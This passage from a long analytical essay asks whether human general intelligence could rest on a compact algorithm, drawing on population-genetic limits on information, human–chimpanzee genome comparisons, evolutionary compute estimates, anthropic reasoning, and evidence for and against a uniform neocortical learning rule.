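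Kimura's and Worden's limits are lower by a factor of about N because they describe very strong selection. Suppose one individual has a new gene version, and selection is so harsh that only its carrier breeds. The version takes over in one generation, and the population gains exactly one bit for each bit of cost. If the version has only a slight advantage, its chance of taking over is only slightly better than chance alone would give it. The population then gains very little information, but the cost is even smaller, so it can gain up to N bits for each bit of cost. Under stronger selection, much of the cost goes toward making a version spread faster, which doesn't affect the final genome.

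Hledík and colleagues have no equally general proof for how much information selection can maintain, but they solve simple cases. Take a single site with one good and one bad version. Under strong selection the site holds one bit. Harmful mutations arise there Nμ times per generation, and removing each costs about 1/(N ln 2), so:

bits maintained per bit of cost ≈ ln 2/μ

Under weak selection with advantage s, and with few mutations, the site holds about N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits and costs Nμs²/(2 ln 2) per generation. Dividing one by the other removes s and leaves N/μ. When mutations are more common, the result becomes:

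bits maintained per bit of cost ≈ N/[μ(1 + 4Nμ)]

In a population much larger than 1/μ, this approaches 1/(4μ²), the same inverse square that Watkins derived and Wei Dai saw in his simulation.

With the human error rate of 10^-8 and 10,000 breeding individuals, strong selection can maintain about 69 million bits per bit of cost, which is close to Yudkowsky's estimate of 10^8 letters. Weak selection can maintain about 10^12 bits per bit of cost, over a hundred times what the human genome could hold at 2 bits per letter.

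The researchers tested the weak-selection case by simulating a population of 40 individuals, each with 1,000 independently inherited sites. The good version of each site raised fitness by one per cent. After the population settled down, each site had the good version only about two thirds of the time and held 0.088 bits, so all the sites together held 88 bits, at a cost of 0.0012 bits per generation. This is 71,000 bits per bit of cost, just below the predicted 74,000 and about 50 times what strong selection could have achieved. Fitness in this model is multiplicative, so Worden's objection to simple addition does not apply, though each site still has a separate effect.

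In larger simulations, with 10,000 sites, the advantage faded in two cases. Populations that reproduced without sex maintained less information at any given cost. Strong selection was less efficient even with sex, because good versions at some sites happened to occur alongside bad versions at others.

### What 300,000 generations could add

The old and new limits give very different answers for the same history. Take a sexual species with 10,000 breeding individuals and follow it for 300,000 generations. At one bit per generation it gains 300,000 bits, or 37.5 kilobytes. If selection has a cost of one bit per generation, the bound from Hledík and colleagues allows:

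2 × 10,000 × 1 × 300,000 = 6 × 10^9 bits = 750 megabytes

That is almost enough to rewrite the entire human genome. The table adds Worden's illustrative rate for the brain and a much lower cost of 0.03 bits, from an example by Hledík and colleagues.

| Limit | Bits per generation | Total after 300,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Worden's illustrative rate for the brain | 0.1 | 3.75 kilobytes |
| One bit per generation | 1 | 37.5 kilobytes |
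| Hledík and colleagues, at a cost of 0.03 bits | 600 | 22.5 megabytes |
| Hledík and colleagues, at a cost of 1 bit | 20,000 | 750 megabytes |

No real species is likely to have come near the highest figure. Hledík and colleagues say that some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and that changes in the environment could have reversed earlier gains. Mutation also takes time to supply new variants. In their model of a single site, information builds up over about 1/μ generations, where μ is the mutation rate per site. At the human rate, that is 100 million generations. In 300,000 generations, chance alone would replace only about 0.3 per cent of the genome's letters, and weak selection would not be much faster. Selection strong enough to speed this up would lose much of the efficiency that the highest figure requires.

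The old limits remain a fair guide to designs that need exact specification. If a single wrong letter disables an enzyme or a receptor, selection against the error is strong, and the population can protect only tens of millions of such letters for each bit of selection. The limits do not apply to traits such as height, which depend on thousands of small adjustments. The brain's design probably includes both kinds of information, since the proteins that guide axons have to work, but the number of cells in a region or the strength of a chemical gradient can vary a little without serious harm.

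Weak selection could also have stored some information in the roughly 2.8 billion letters outside the measured functional DNA. If each letter held a hundredth of a bit, they would add 3.5 megabytes. Nobody has shown that they hold this much, but the speed-limit argument no longer rules it out.

For a sexual species like ours, the theoretical limit on how much information selection can store is now so high that the length of the genome is the tighter limit. Anyone who argues from evolution for a design much smaller than the genome therefore has to show that selection actually stored far less than the theory allows.

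## What the evolutionary record suggests

Natural selection could in theory have stored a long design for the brain, so some supporters of the compact-algorithm thesis argue from what evolution did in practice. One argument is that humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, so whatever makes humans generally intelligent must be a small change to an existing design. Another is that natural selection produced intelligence without foresight, so intelligence cannot require a very intricate design.

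### The genetic distance from chimpanzees

*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) dates the split between humans and chimpanzees to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, or roughly 300,000 generations. Where the two genomes line up, they differ at about 35 million letters, a little over one per cent. However, Yoo and colleagues found that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome does not line up one-to-one with another ape's. Much of the mismatch is in repetitive DNA, which changes quickly and which alignment programs handle badly.

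The 35 million letters give a rough idea of how long a list of the relevant changes could be. About half of them, 17.5 million, changed on the human side. If they fell evenly across the genome, 10.7 per cent, or 1.9 million, would be in the 332 million letters that Christmas and colleagues found to be under selection. It takes about 10.5 bits to record where each change falls among those letters and what the new letter is:

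1.9 × 10^6 changes × 10.5 bits = 2 × 10^7 bits = 2.5 megabytes

Most of these changes probably don't affect the brain. If one in a hundred does, the list of those that matter would take up about 40 kilobytes. The estimate leaves out insertions, deletions, duplications and DNA that became functional only recently. It also counts letters that still vary from person to person. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* separates this variation from true species differences by comparing eight human sequences with twelve from other apes.

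Duplications take up very little space in such a list. Each can be described by where the original starts, how long it is and where the copy goes, which takes three numbers of up to 32 bits each, or 12 bytes. Yoo and colleagues point to three human-specific genes or gene families that earlier work had linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex, and all of them arose by duplication. SRGAP2C makes synapses mature more slowly and lets neurons form more of them. NOTCH2NL keeps stem cells in the developing cortex dividing for longer before they become neurons. ARHGAP11B also makes cells that produce neurons multiply, an ability it gained through a one-letter change after the duplication. When researchers put ARHGAP11B into marmoset fetuses, the animals grew a larger and more folded neocortex.

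*The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* proposes that extra copies of one protein segment were the main cause of brain expansion in monkeys, apes and humans. That change would have a very short description, but the evidence is mostly a correlation between copy number and brain size. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* instead attributes human brain growth to many processes that reinforced one another, some within an individual's lifetime and others across generations, in which case no single gene would account for the growth.

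### A scaled-up primate brain

The human brain is about three times the size of a great ape's. If it also followed a new plan, the list of changes would have to include that plan. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain does not follow a new plan. Her laboratory counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei and counting the nuclei in a sample.

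In rodents, neurons get larger as brains gain more of them, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is only 10 or 11 times as heavy. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, about as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. A rodent brain of the same weight would have only 12 billion. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that some other primates have a higher ratio of cortical neurons to neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum than humans do.

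Apart from the modern human figure, the numbers below are predictions from brain size.

| Species | Neurons in the brain (billions) |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 28 |
| Gorilla | 33 |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 |
| Modern human | 86 |

Going from 28 billion neurons to the human brain's 86 billion takes log₂(86/28), or about 1.6, doublings. In the simplest model, fewer than two extra rounds of cell division would be enough, and changing one number in a program could add them. Herculano-Houzel thinks the main obstacle was energy. Each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain needs about 516. She suggests that our ancestors could get enough energy for this only after they began to cook.

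The number of neurons does not fully explain intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) found in *The elephant brain in numbers* that the African elephant has 257 billion neurons, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum. Humans have more neurons in the cerebral cortex, about 16 billion compared with the elephant's 6 billion. But researchers using a different counting method reported about 37 billion in the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale, so humans do not rank first in cortical neurons either.

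Humans may also differ from other primates in how their cortex is divided. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, in which the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel's group later counted neurons instead of measuring area and found that the prefrontal region holds about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates, though the result depends on where one draws the region's boundary. Even if Brodmann was right, a change that enlarges one region more than the others could have a short description.

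### How much of the gap is culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance mainly to cumulative culture. People learn from one another, add small improvements and pass on more than any individual could work out alone. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861 and turned to nardoo, a fern that local people knew how to prepare safely. The explorers had the same kind of brain but lacked this knowledge, and they skipped part of the preparation. They grew weaker however much they ate, and most of the party died.

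Henrich also draws on a 2007 experiment in which Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and cause and effect, but the children were far better at copying a solution that someone had shown them. The comparison somewhat favours the chimpanzees, since many of them were fully grown and the children's brains were not. But the timing of human history also supports Henrich's argument. Brains had reached roughly their present size by 300,000 years ago, while farming, writing and science all appeared within the last 12,000 years, too recently for new brain genes to explain them.

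If Henrich is right, much of what separates a modern engineer from a chimpanzee is learned, and the genetic change could be even smaller than the difference in achievements suggests. It might consist largely of a stronger tendency to copy others and a brain big enough to hold what they teach. But then the change would be an addition that made an ape's existing abilities far more productive, rather than a recipe for general intelligence.

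The same difficulty remains without Henrich's theory. In terms of description length, the comparison with chimpanzees says:

K(human brain design) ≤ K(ancestor's design) + K(changes) + c

The changes that separate the human brain from that of our common ancestor with chimpanzees may have a short description, but a description of the ancestor's brain could take many megabytes. Similarly, a programmer can let an operating system use more memory by changing one constant, but the operating system is still millions of lines long. The human–chimpanzee argument therefore supports a short description of the changes, but it supports a short algorithm for general intelligence only if the ancestor's brain already contained a compact general learner separable from the rest of its design.

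### The cost of rerunning evolution

The argument from blind search covers the whole design, including the part humans share with other apes. It has some force against a completely unstructured target. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. If each had been an independent random guess, they could have hit a target of at most about 133 bits (log₂ 10^40). An animal's design is much longer, so natural selection must have built it up from partial successes.

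Evolution can find a design with a long description if partial progress toward it is useful. Suppose a lock has 1,000 two-way switches and opens only when all of them are right. Nobody will open it by trial and error. If a light comes on beside each correct switch, anyone can open it in at most 1,000 flips, though the combination is still 1,000 bits long. Evolution's success is evidence that there was a path to general intelligence on which each improvement was useful by itself, but it does not show that general intelligence has a short description.

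Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two ways of using evolution's success to predict human-level AI. Engineers might find the problem manageable because evolution solved it, or they might simulate evolution on fast computers. To cost the simulation, Shulman and Bostrom assume 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, about as many as a fruit fly has, and add a factor of ten for other animals. Depending on the detail of the model, one neuron takes between 1 and 10^10 arithmetic operations per second. Fitting a billion years into one year requires running a billion times faster than life:

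10^25 neurons × (1 to 10^10) operations per second × 10^9 = 10^34 to 10^44 operations per second

They put the lower end at 10^31, a thousandth of what these assumptions imply. The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10^16. They thought engineers could reduce the requirement by many orders of magnitude, since much of natural selection is for things like resistance to parasites, but they could not say whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders.

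In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) made a similar estimate while forecasting when AI would transform the economy. She took nematodes, tiny worms with a few hundred neurons, as the typical ancestor. If 10^21 of them were alive at a time and each performed 10^4 operations per second, nervous systems would carry out 10^25 operations per second. Over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, that totals 10^41 operations. This is close to the 3 × 10^41 or so needed to run Shulman and Bostrom's least demanding simulation for a year, though both estimates are highly uncertain because the numbers of animals and neurons are.

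Sempere (2022) objects in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* that a simulation would also have to include the animals' environment. Shulman and Bostrom had considered this and thought a simpler, artificial environment would probably work better than a copy of nature. Cotra gave a 10 per cent chance that the evolution estimate was the right guide to how much computation training would take, and about a 90 per cent chance that the estimated amount or less would be enough with 2020 methods. The largest AI training runs of 2025, at a few times 10^26 operations, used less than a hundred-trillionth of that amount.

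These figures estimate the computation needed for one very wasteful way of searching, and human engineers may have much more efficient ones. A search that takes 10^41 operations could produce a program of a thousand lines or of ten million.

### Observers exist only where the search succeeded

Shulman and Bostrom's main concern is that evolution's success may be weak evidence of how hard it was to find intelligence. They compare a case where most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with one where only one in 10^1000 does. In both cases, every species that can ask how hard this was lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. In the second case, a fair estimate of how much search evolution needed would have to include all the planets where the search failed.

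How much this matters depends on a dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand exist, each in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random one of the people who exist. Everyone in the small group is in one of those rooms, but only one in a hundred of the large group is, so the small group is 100 times as likely as the large one. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours the large group by 100 to 1, which cancels this out and leaves the two equally likely.

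The self-indication assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion from almost no evidence. The self-sampling assumption doesn't favour this view in the same way, so anyone who relies on it has to look for other evidence in the history of life.

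The objection weakens claims about how easy general intelligence is to find much more than claims about how short its description is. In Kimura's terms, an event with a probability of one in 10^1000 supplies log₂ 10^1000, or 3,322, bits. Even that much luck would add only 415 bytes to what selection could store without it. For luck to supply a megabyte of design, the odds would have to be one in 2^8,000,000.

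The timing of human evolution is another clue. Suppose intelligence needed n steps in sequence, each so unlikely that it would normally take longer than Earth's habitable lifetime. Among the planets that complete all the steps in time, the share that finish within the first fraction f of that lifetime is fⁿ. Earth will probably stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, so humans appeared when roughly four fifths of the time had passed. With seven such steps, 0.8^7, or 21 per cent, of successful planets would finish this early. With a hundred, about one in five billion would. Intelligence may have needed a few such steps, but it very probably did not need a long series of them.

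By the same reasoning, Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since the split from chimpanzees. That leaves room for one, and *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a case in which a "hard module" containing most of the complexity of intelligence appeared by luck between chimpanzee and human, replacing a cruder part that did a similar job. The change from chimpanzee to human would then account for most of the design's length, contrary to the usual argument. But by the calculation above, a module of any great length would require extreme luck.

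### Crows, octopuses and elephants

Intelligent observers will always find that their own ancestors evolved intelligence, but they won't necessarily find clever animals in other lineages. Shulman and Bostrom therefore give weight to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large brains, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and hide food from thieves. A captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

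These cases are good evidence that a simple nervous system can evolve to a crow's level of ability without extraordinary luck. Luck could still have been needed before the common ancestor, since all these animals inherited neurons from it. In a set of slides, Shulman also suggests that this ancestor may have happened to have an unusually extensible nervous system. Luck could also have been needed to get from the crow's level to ours, since no other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, though humans may have prevented others from doing so by taking over the niche and helping to wipe out their closest relatives.

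Alternatively, an octopus or a crow might behave cleverly by means that could never scale up to human intelligence, much as a chess program cannot be extended to run a business. Judging this requires comparing brains as well as behaviour. Birds lack the six-layered neocortex of mammals, but they have regions that process sight and sound through a similar sequence of connections. Biologists long disagreed about whether birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor.

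In February 2025, *Science* published several studies of the question. In one, Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and colleagues tracked when and where neurons form in chickens, mice and geckos, and which genes they use. Neurons with similar roles in the sensory circuits of birds and mammals came from different parts of the embryonic brain, at different stages, and with different patterns of gene activity. The researchers concluded that the circuits had evolved separately. In another, Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues mapped cell types in the chicken brain and found that inhibitory neurons, which quieten other cells, closely resembled those of mammals. Some excitatory neurons did too, but others had diverged.

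If birds and mammals separately evolved similar circuits from partly different materials, there was more than one workable design, which makes sophisticated animal intelligence easier for evolution to find. This leaves open how long the description is, because the two groups might run the same short learning rule on different hardware, or they might have long, unrelated designs that produce similar behaviour. Neuroscientists would have to work out what the circuits compute to tell which is true.

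## Whether the neocortex runs one learning algorithm

The neocortex contains the circuits that matter most for this question in mammals. People need it to see, speak and plan, and in 1978 the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that it does all three in basically the same way. If he was right, the learning algorithm behind human intelligence may take no longer to describe than one small circuit.

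### Layers and columns

The human neocortex is a folded sheet 2 to 4 millimetres thick. Flattened out, it would cover about 2,000 square centimetres, a little more than three sheets of A4 paper. Its neurons, about 16 billion of them, lie in six layers with different connections. Layer 4 receives much of the input from the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes on signals from the eyes, ears and skin. Layers 2 and 3 send signals mainly to other parts of the cortex. Layer 5 sends signals to the rest of the brain and the spinal cord, and layer 6 sends many back to the thalamus.

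Anatomists divide the sheet into areas, partly by small differences in the layers. A widely used map from 2016 has 180 areas in each hemisphere. The primary visual cortex, at the back of the head, handles the early stages of vision, and the primary auditory cortex does the same for hearing. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, contributes to planning.

Mountcastle discovered in the 1950s that the cortex also has a vertical organisation. When he pushed an electrode straight down through the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch, every neuron along its path responded to the same kind of contact at the same place on the body. When the electrode went in at a slant, the responses changed abruptly every half a millimetre or so. He called these vertical groups of neurons columns.

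In his 1978 essay, Mountcastle argued that the areas of the neocortex look alike because they all perform the same basic operation. On this view, the visual cortex processes vision because its input comes from the eyes, not because of its internal structure, and the same tissue would do something else if it had different connections.

Jeff Hawkins brought the idea to a wide audience in *On Intelligence* (2004). He proposed that the shared algorithm remembers sequences and predicts what comes next. In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he added that each of roughly 150,000 cortical columns learns its own models of objects, and that the columns settle on an interpretation by voting. Kurzweil's billion repeated pattern recognisers are a version of the same idea.

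### What a uniform cortex would save

If one circuit does vision, language and planning, a description of the neocortex needs to specify that circuit only once:

K(neocortex) ≤ K(one circuit) + K(settings for each area) + K(wiring between areas) + c

Some illustrative numbers show how small this could be. In its simplest form, the framework in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* has three tables of connections between cell types, one for connections within an area and one for each direction between areas. With 100 cell types and one byte per entry, the tables would take up 30 kilobytes. A list of every possible one-way link among 180 areas would have 180 × 179 = 32,220 entries and, at one byte each, take up another 32 kilobytes. Fifty adjustable settings per area, at ten bits each, would add 11 kilobytes. The total is 73 kilobytes, or about 1,800 lines of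 code at 40 characters a line.

This leaves out how individual neurons behave, how synapses change and everything outside the neocortex. But it suggests that the plan for a uniform cortex could be measured in kilobytes, far below the limit the genome sets.

People who call the cortex uniform may mean that its areas have the same anatomy, that their synapses change by the same learning rule, or that they perform the same computation once they have learned. These claims are largely independent. If an engineer trains one copy of a neural network on photographs and another on speech, the copies have the same structure and learning rule but end up computing different things. Two areas could also look the same under a microscope and learn by different rules. The compact-algorithm thesis depends on the claim of a shared learning rule, but most of the evidence concerns the other two.

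### How similar the areas look

In 1980 Rockel, Hiorns and Powell counted neurons in narrow strips through the full depth of the cortex. They found about 110 neurons per strip in almost every area of five species, from mouse to human. The exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, which had about two and a half times as many. This uniformity has not held up well. In 2008 Herculano-Houzel's group found that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex varies threefold between primate species.

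Cell types and their connections are a better argument for similarity. Excitatory neurons connect strongly to others of their own type. Of the three broad classes of inhibitory neuron, one acts on the cell bodies of excitatory neurons, one on their outer branches, and one mostly on other inhibitory neurons. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* cites such patterns, which recur across areas and species, as a sign of a single underlying algorithm. However, the most detailed reconstructions it describes cover a column of mouse touch cortex and a cubic millimetre each of mouse visual cortex and human temporal cortex. None comes from the frontal lobe, where critics expect the largest differences.

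The best-known critics are the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and his colleagues Marblestone and Dean, who asked in *The atoms of neural computation* (2014) whether the search for a single cortical circuit was misguided. Their companion piece, *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* (2014), sets out the anatomical case against uniformity. About 75 per cent of inhibitory neurons in the primary visual cortex contain the protein parvalbumin, whereas in the prefrontal cortex the largest group, about 45 per cent, contains calretinin instead. Pyramidal cells in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines, the tiny outgrowths that receive most excitatory synapses, as those in the primary visual cortex. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex weaken briefly with repeated use, but some in the frontal cortex strengthen, which may help sustain activity after a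 stimulus ends.

Recent atlases classify cells by which genes they use. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues compared the visual cortex of mice with a motor area at the other end of the cortex. The two areas shared nearly all their types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron occurred in only one of them. In 2023 Nikolas Jorstad and colleagues found the same 24 broad classes of cell in all eight areas of the human cortex they examined. The proportions of the excitatory classes varied considerably between areas, and the primary visual cortex had some specialised inhibitory cells.

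The areas therefore do not have identical anatomy. But many of the differences are in amount, such as a higher density of spines or a different mix of cells, and a programmer could write these as settings. Differences in gene expression are harder to interpret. Some may only reflect where a neuron sends its axon, while others may change how its synapses learn.

Marcus and colleagues also explain how a cortex that looks uniform could have different learning rules. Development might lay down the same layers and cell shapes everywhere, with molecular labels then guiding what they call the "last mile" of wiring. One layer 5 cell might form synapses only with cells that carry a matching label, while another of the same shape but with a different label might strengthen whichever connections are active together. An anatomist who looked only at shapes and layers would see no difference. This is a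 hypothesis, but it shows why similar anatomy is weak evidence of a shared learning rule.

### Visual input in a ferret's auditory cortex

A more direct test of Mountcastle's idea is to send an area of the cortex input from the wrong sense. Mriganka Sur's laboratory did this in newborn ferrets by cutting the inputs to the part of the thalamus that normally receives signals from the ears. Fibres from the eyes then grew into it. The researchers left its connections to the primary auditory cortex intact, so that area developed while receiving signals from the eyes.

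In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds best to lines at a particular angle, and neighbouring neurons respond best to similar angles. These angles form a map across the surface, with points called pinwheels around which every angle appears in turn. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) looked for such a map in four rewired ferrets by imaging the auditory cortex while the animals saw striped patterns.

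They found one, although it was less orderly than the map in a normal visual cortex, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5. But the researchers found no statistical difference in how selective individual cells were, comparing 42 cells in the rewired cortex with 48 in a normal visual cortex. The long-range connections within the cortex had changed too. A tracer injected at one point reached about 12 separate clusters of cells, as in a visual cortex, compared with about four in a normal auditory cortex.

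A normal auditory cortex did not respond to the same patterns, so the visual input had shaped the circuit. The experiment doesn't show whether the disorder in the map came from the auditory cortex's own design or from the poorer visual signals it received.

Sur's group then tested whether ferrets could use this cortex to see. They trained the animals to respond differently to lights and sounds, then showed them lights where only the rewired pathway could detect them. The ferrets responded to these as lights, and largely lost this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

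Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, dispute what these experiments prove. They say an area has reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation it does not normally perform, and contributes to behaviour by doing so. The ferrets' auditory cortex had a new input and a map of angles, but detecting a light does not require knowing the angle of a line. They conclude that the auditory cortex was applying a general signal-detection ability to a new source. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision. That doesn't show that they used the map of angles either.

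This objection weakens the idea that the cortex can change its function more than it weakens cortical uniformity. Makin and Krakauer point out that Sur's own group thought the simplest explanation was that primary sensory areas perform similar operations for every sense, which is Mountcastle's hypothesis limited to sensory areas.

Marcus and colleagues note that the visual and auditory areas share some of the molecular cues that guide incoming fibres, and that they knew of no published success in rerouting vision to a less similar area, such as the prefrontal cortex. Such an experiment would be a much better test of whether one circuit can handle both perception and planning.

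### Blind readers and deaf cats

Brain scans in the 1990s showed activity in the primary visual cortex of blind people while they read Braille by touch. To test whether this activity helps them read, researchers briefly disrupted the cortex with magnetic pulses. Makin and Krakauer report that pulses over the back of the head doubled reading errors compared with pulses into the air. They are suspicious of the result because pulses over the brain area for the reading hand had less effect, though that area should matter at least as much for touch. The effects of the pulses can also spread to other parts of the brain, and later work found that the same stimulation disrupts blind people's processing of word meanings. The errors may therefore have had little to do with touch.

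In a case from 2000, a woman who had been blind from birth and read Braille fluently had strokes in both occipital lobes, which contain the visual cortex. She could still feel the dots but could no longer read them. This is evidence that the occipital lobes played a role in her Braille reading. But the damage was not confined to the primary visual cortex, so the case doesn't show that this area had learned to process touch.

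Most later findings concern higher visual areas, which seem to keep their usual role when their input changes. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* describes an area that responds to moving objects in sighted people and to moving sounds and touches in blind people. Other areas keep their preference for faces, tools or scenes when people hear or feel them. Makin and Krakauer add that some of this ability is already present in sighted people. For example, the area for the visual form of words also became active when sighted people who had learned Braille read with their fingers.

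Cats born deaf are better than hearing cats at locating lights at the edge of their vision. When researchers temporarily cooled an auditory area that normally locates sounds, the deaf cats lost this advantage, while hearing cats saw as well as before. In another study, cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on where deaf cats looked, even though years of deafness should have left it available for other functions.

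Makin and Krakauer conclude that the cortex has a structural blueprint that experience can adjust but not replace, even early in development. They also cite children born with dense cataracts who later had surgery. Some were as old as 12, yet they had some sight immediately afterward and were fooled by a visual illusion that depends on perspective. This should not have happened if other senses had completely taken over their visual cortex.

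*Pathways of Cross-Modal Access to the Visual Cortex in Late Blindness* treats it as well established that the brain repurposes visual cortex in people blind from birth, and describes two possible routes for nonvisual signals to reach it. The brain may strengthen connections that everyone has between cortical areas, or it may keep connections from the thalamus that normally disappear in infancy because signals from the eyes outcompete them.

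Why each area has a consistent role matters more for the length of the design than whether "reorganisation" is the right word. Experience can't be the whole explanation if areas take on the same role in people who have never seen. Each area may inherit its own specialised circuit, which would make the description longer. Or it may inherit only its place in the network. For example, an area connected to the regions that control reaching and eye movements might learn about location from whatever input it gets. The 32 kilobytes allowed above for wiring between areas would then already cover what the area inherits.

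Reading is a useful test because writing is too recent for evolution to have produced an area for it. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition* reports that the area that handles written words in literate adults responds to faces in adults who never learned to read. In schoolchildren, a preference for words developed in patches of cortex that had previously preferred pictures of tools or limbs. The response to words was clearly learned, but under the model the area was already suited to analysing small combinations of visual features, so part of its role existed before reading was learned.

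### Seeing with the skin

Sensory substitution delivers information from one sense through another without surgery. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues connected a television camera to 400 vibrating points in the back of a dentist's chair. Blind volunteers who could steer the camera learned to recognise objects such as a telephone from the patterns on their skin. A later device, the BrainPort, sends a picture to the tongue as weak electric pulses. When the US Food and Drug Administration allowed its sale in 2015, it cited a study in which 69 per cent of participants passed an object-recognition test after a year of training.

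These results show that the brain can learn to use a kind of signal that no ancestor received, so its learning procedure cannot depend on a fixed format for each sense. They are weaker evidence that every area learns in the same way. Touch already tells people about shape, and the volunteers may have relied on parts of the brain that process shape whichever sense it comes from. Makin and Krakauer mention one result that fits this explanation. After people blind from birth had trained for a long time with a substitution device, body shapes activated the same brain area that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people.

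### One principle or many

Minsky denied that intelligence has a single trick, but his argument did not rest on anatomy. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described the mind as a large collection of simple agents, none of which is intelligent. A child who stacks blocks needs agents that find a block, grasp it, lift it and release it at the right moment, and others that decide when to stop playing. He thought people are resourceful because they have many different methods, so when one fails another can take over.

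One learning rule could still have produced all these methods, as in Turing's child machine. Minsky's view counts against the compact-algorithm thesis only if evolution had to supply many of the methods before learning began.

More specifically, Marcus and colleagues suggest that the cortex has a stock of distinct building blocks, comparable to the basic instructions of a microprocessor. They give a preliminary list of ten computations that may need different circuits.

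In a 2020 blog post, Steven Byrnes replied to each entry. He argued that the cortex runs one algorithm, which builds "generative models" that each predict some inputs or the activity of other models. Models that don't contradict each other can combine, so a model of "purple" and a model of "jar" can form a model of a purple jar. The brain then searches for the combination that best fits what it senses.

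| Computation | Where Marcus and colleagues place it | Byrnes's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid perceptual classification | Visual system | The algorithm does this everywhere |
| Recognising patterns in space and time | Sensory areas | This is how models exchange predictions |
| Efficient coding of inputs | Sensory and other systems | Happens wherever signals enter an area |
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex | Active models fade gradually |
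| Decision making | Prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia | The basal ganglia favour models that predict reward |
| Routing information | Many areas | Each model has fixed destinations for its predictions |
| Gain control (adjusting sensitivity) | Many areas | Part of the common algorithm |
| Putting events in order | Language, motor and prefrontal areas | All areas learn sequences |
| Representing and transforming variables | Motor and higher areas | All areas use the same kind of code |
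| Variable binding | Prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia and higher areas | Models combine into larger ones |

Variable binding means attaching a value to a placeholder, as when a listener takes "dog" to be the subject of a sentence. Marcus has long argued that simple neural networks are bad at it. In Byrnes's example, "You jump", a model of "you" predicts a noun, a model of "jump" predicts a verb, and a third model predicts a sentence with a noun before a verb, so the three fit together.

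Byrnes showed that one algorithm might cover the whole list, but he had no working program that did so. He admitted that he had not looked much into working memory or gain control. His answer on decision making also relies on the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex. This may be good neuroscience, but it moves part of the design outside the cortex without shortening its description. He has since added a warning at the top of the post that he wrote it early in his study of neuroscience and that it contains mistakes and confusions.

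He also allowed that the common algorithm could have different settings in different areas, and that the genome could specify a rough wiring diagram. He expected that visual cortex, if connected to the nerves that control movement, could do the motor cortex's job, but less well. This is a weaker claim than Mountcastle's hypothesis in its simplest form, and it fits the evidence from cell types better.

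Large language models have weakened one of the original arguments against uniformity. Marcus and colleagues wrote in 2014 that artificial networks with a uniform design had made little progress in reasoning or understanding language. Large language models, which consist mostly of one kind of block repeated many times, now do both well enough to write software and prove theorems. This shows that a network built by repeating one unit can acquire very different abilities, though it doesn't show that the cortex works this way.

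A diverse cortex might not need a long description either. If ten building blocks took a thousand lines of code each, the total would be the 10,000 lines that Chollet suggested. Marcus and colleagues thought that Spaun, a model Chris Eliasmith's group published in 2012, came closest to an integrated theory of cortical organisation. It had 2.5 million simulated neurons and a separate module for each function, including vision, working memory and control of an arm. It could perform eight tasks, such as copying a handwritten digit and completing a number pattern, but its designers had built in most of its organisation.

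### Candidate algorithms

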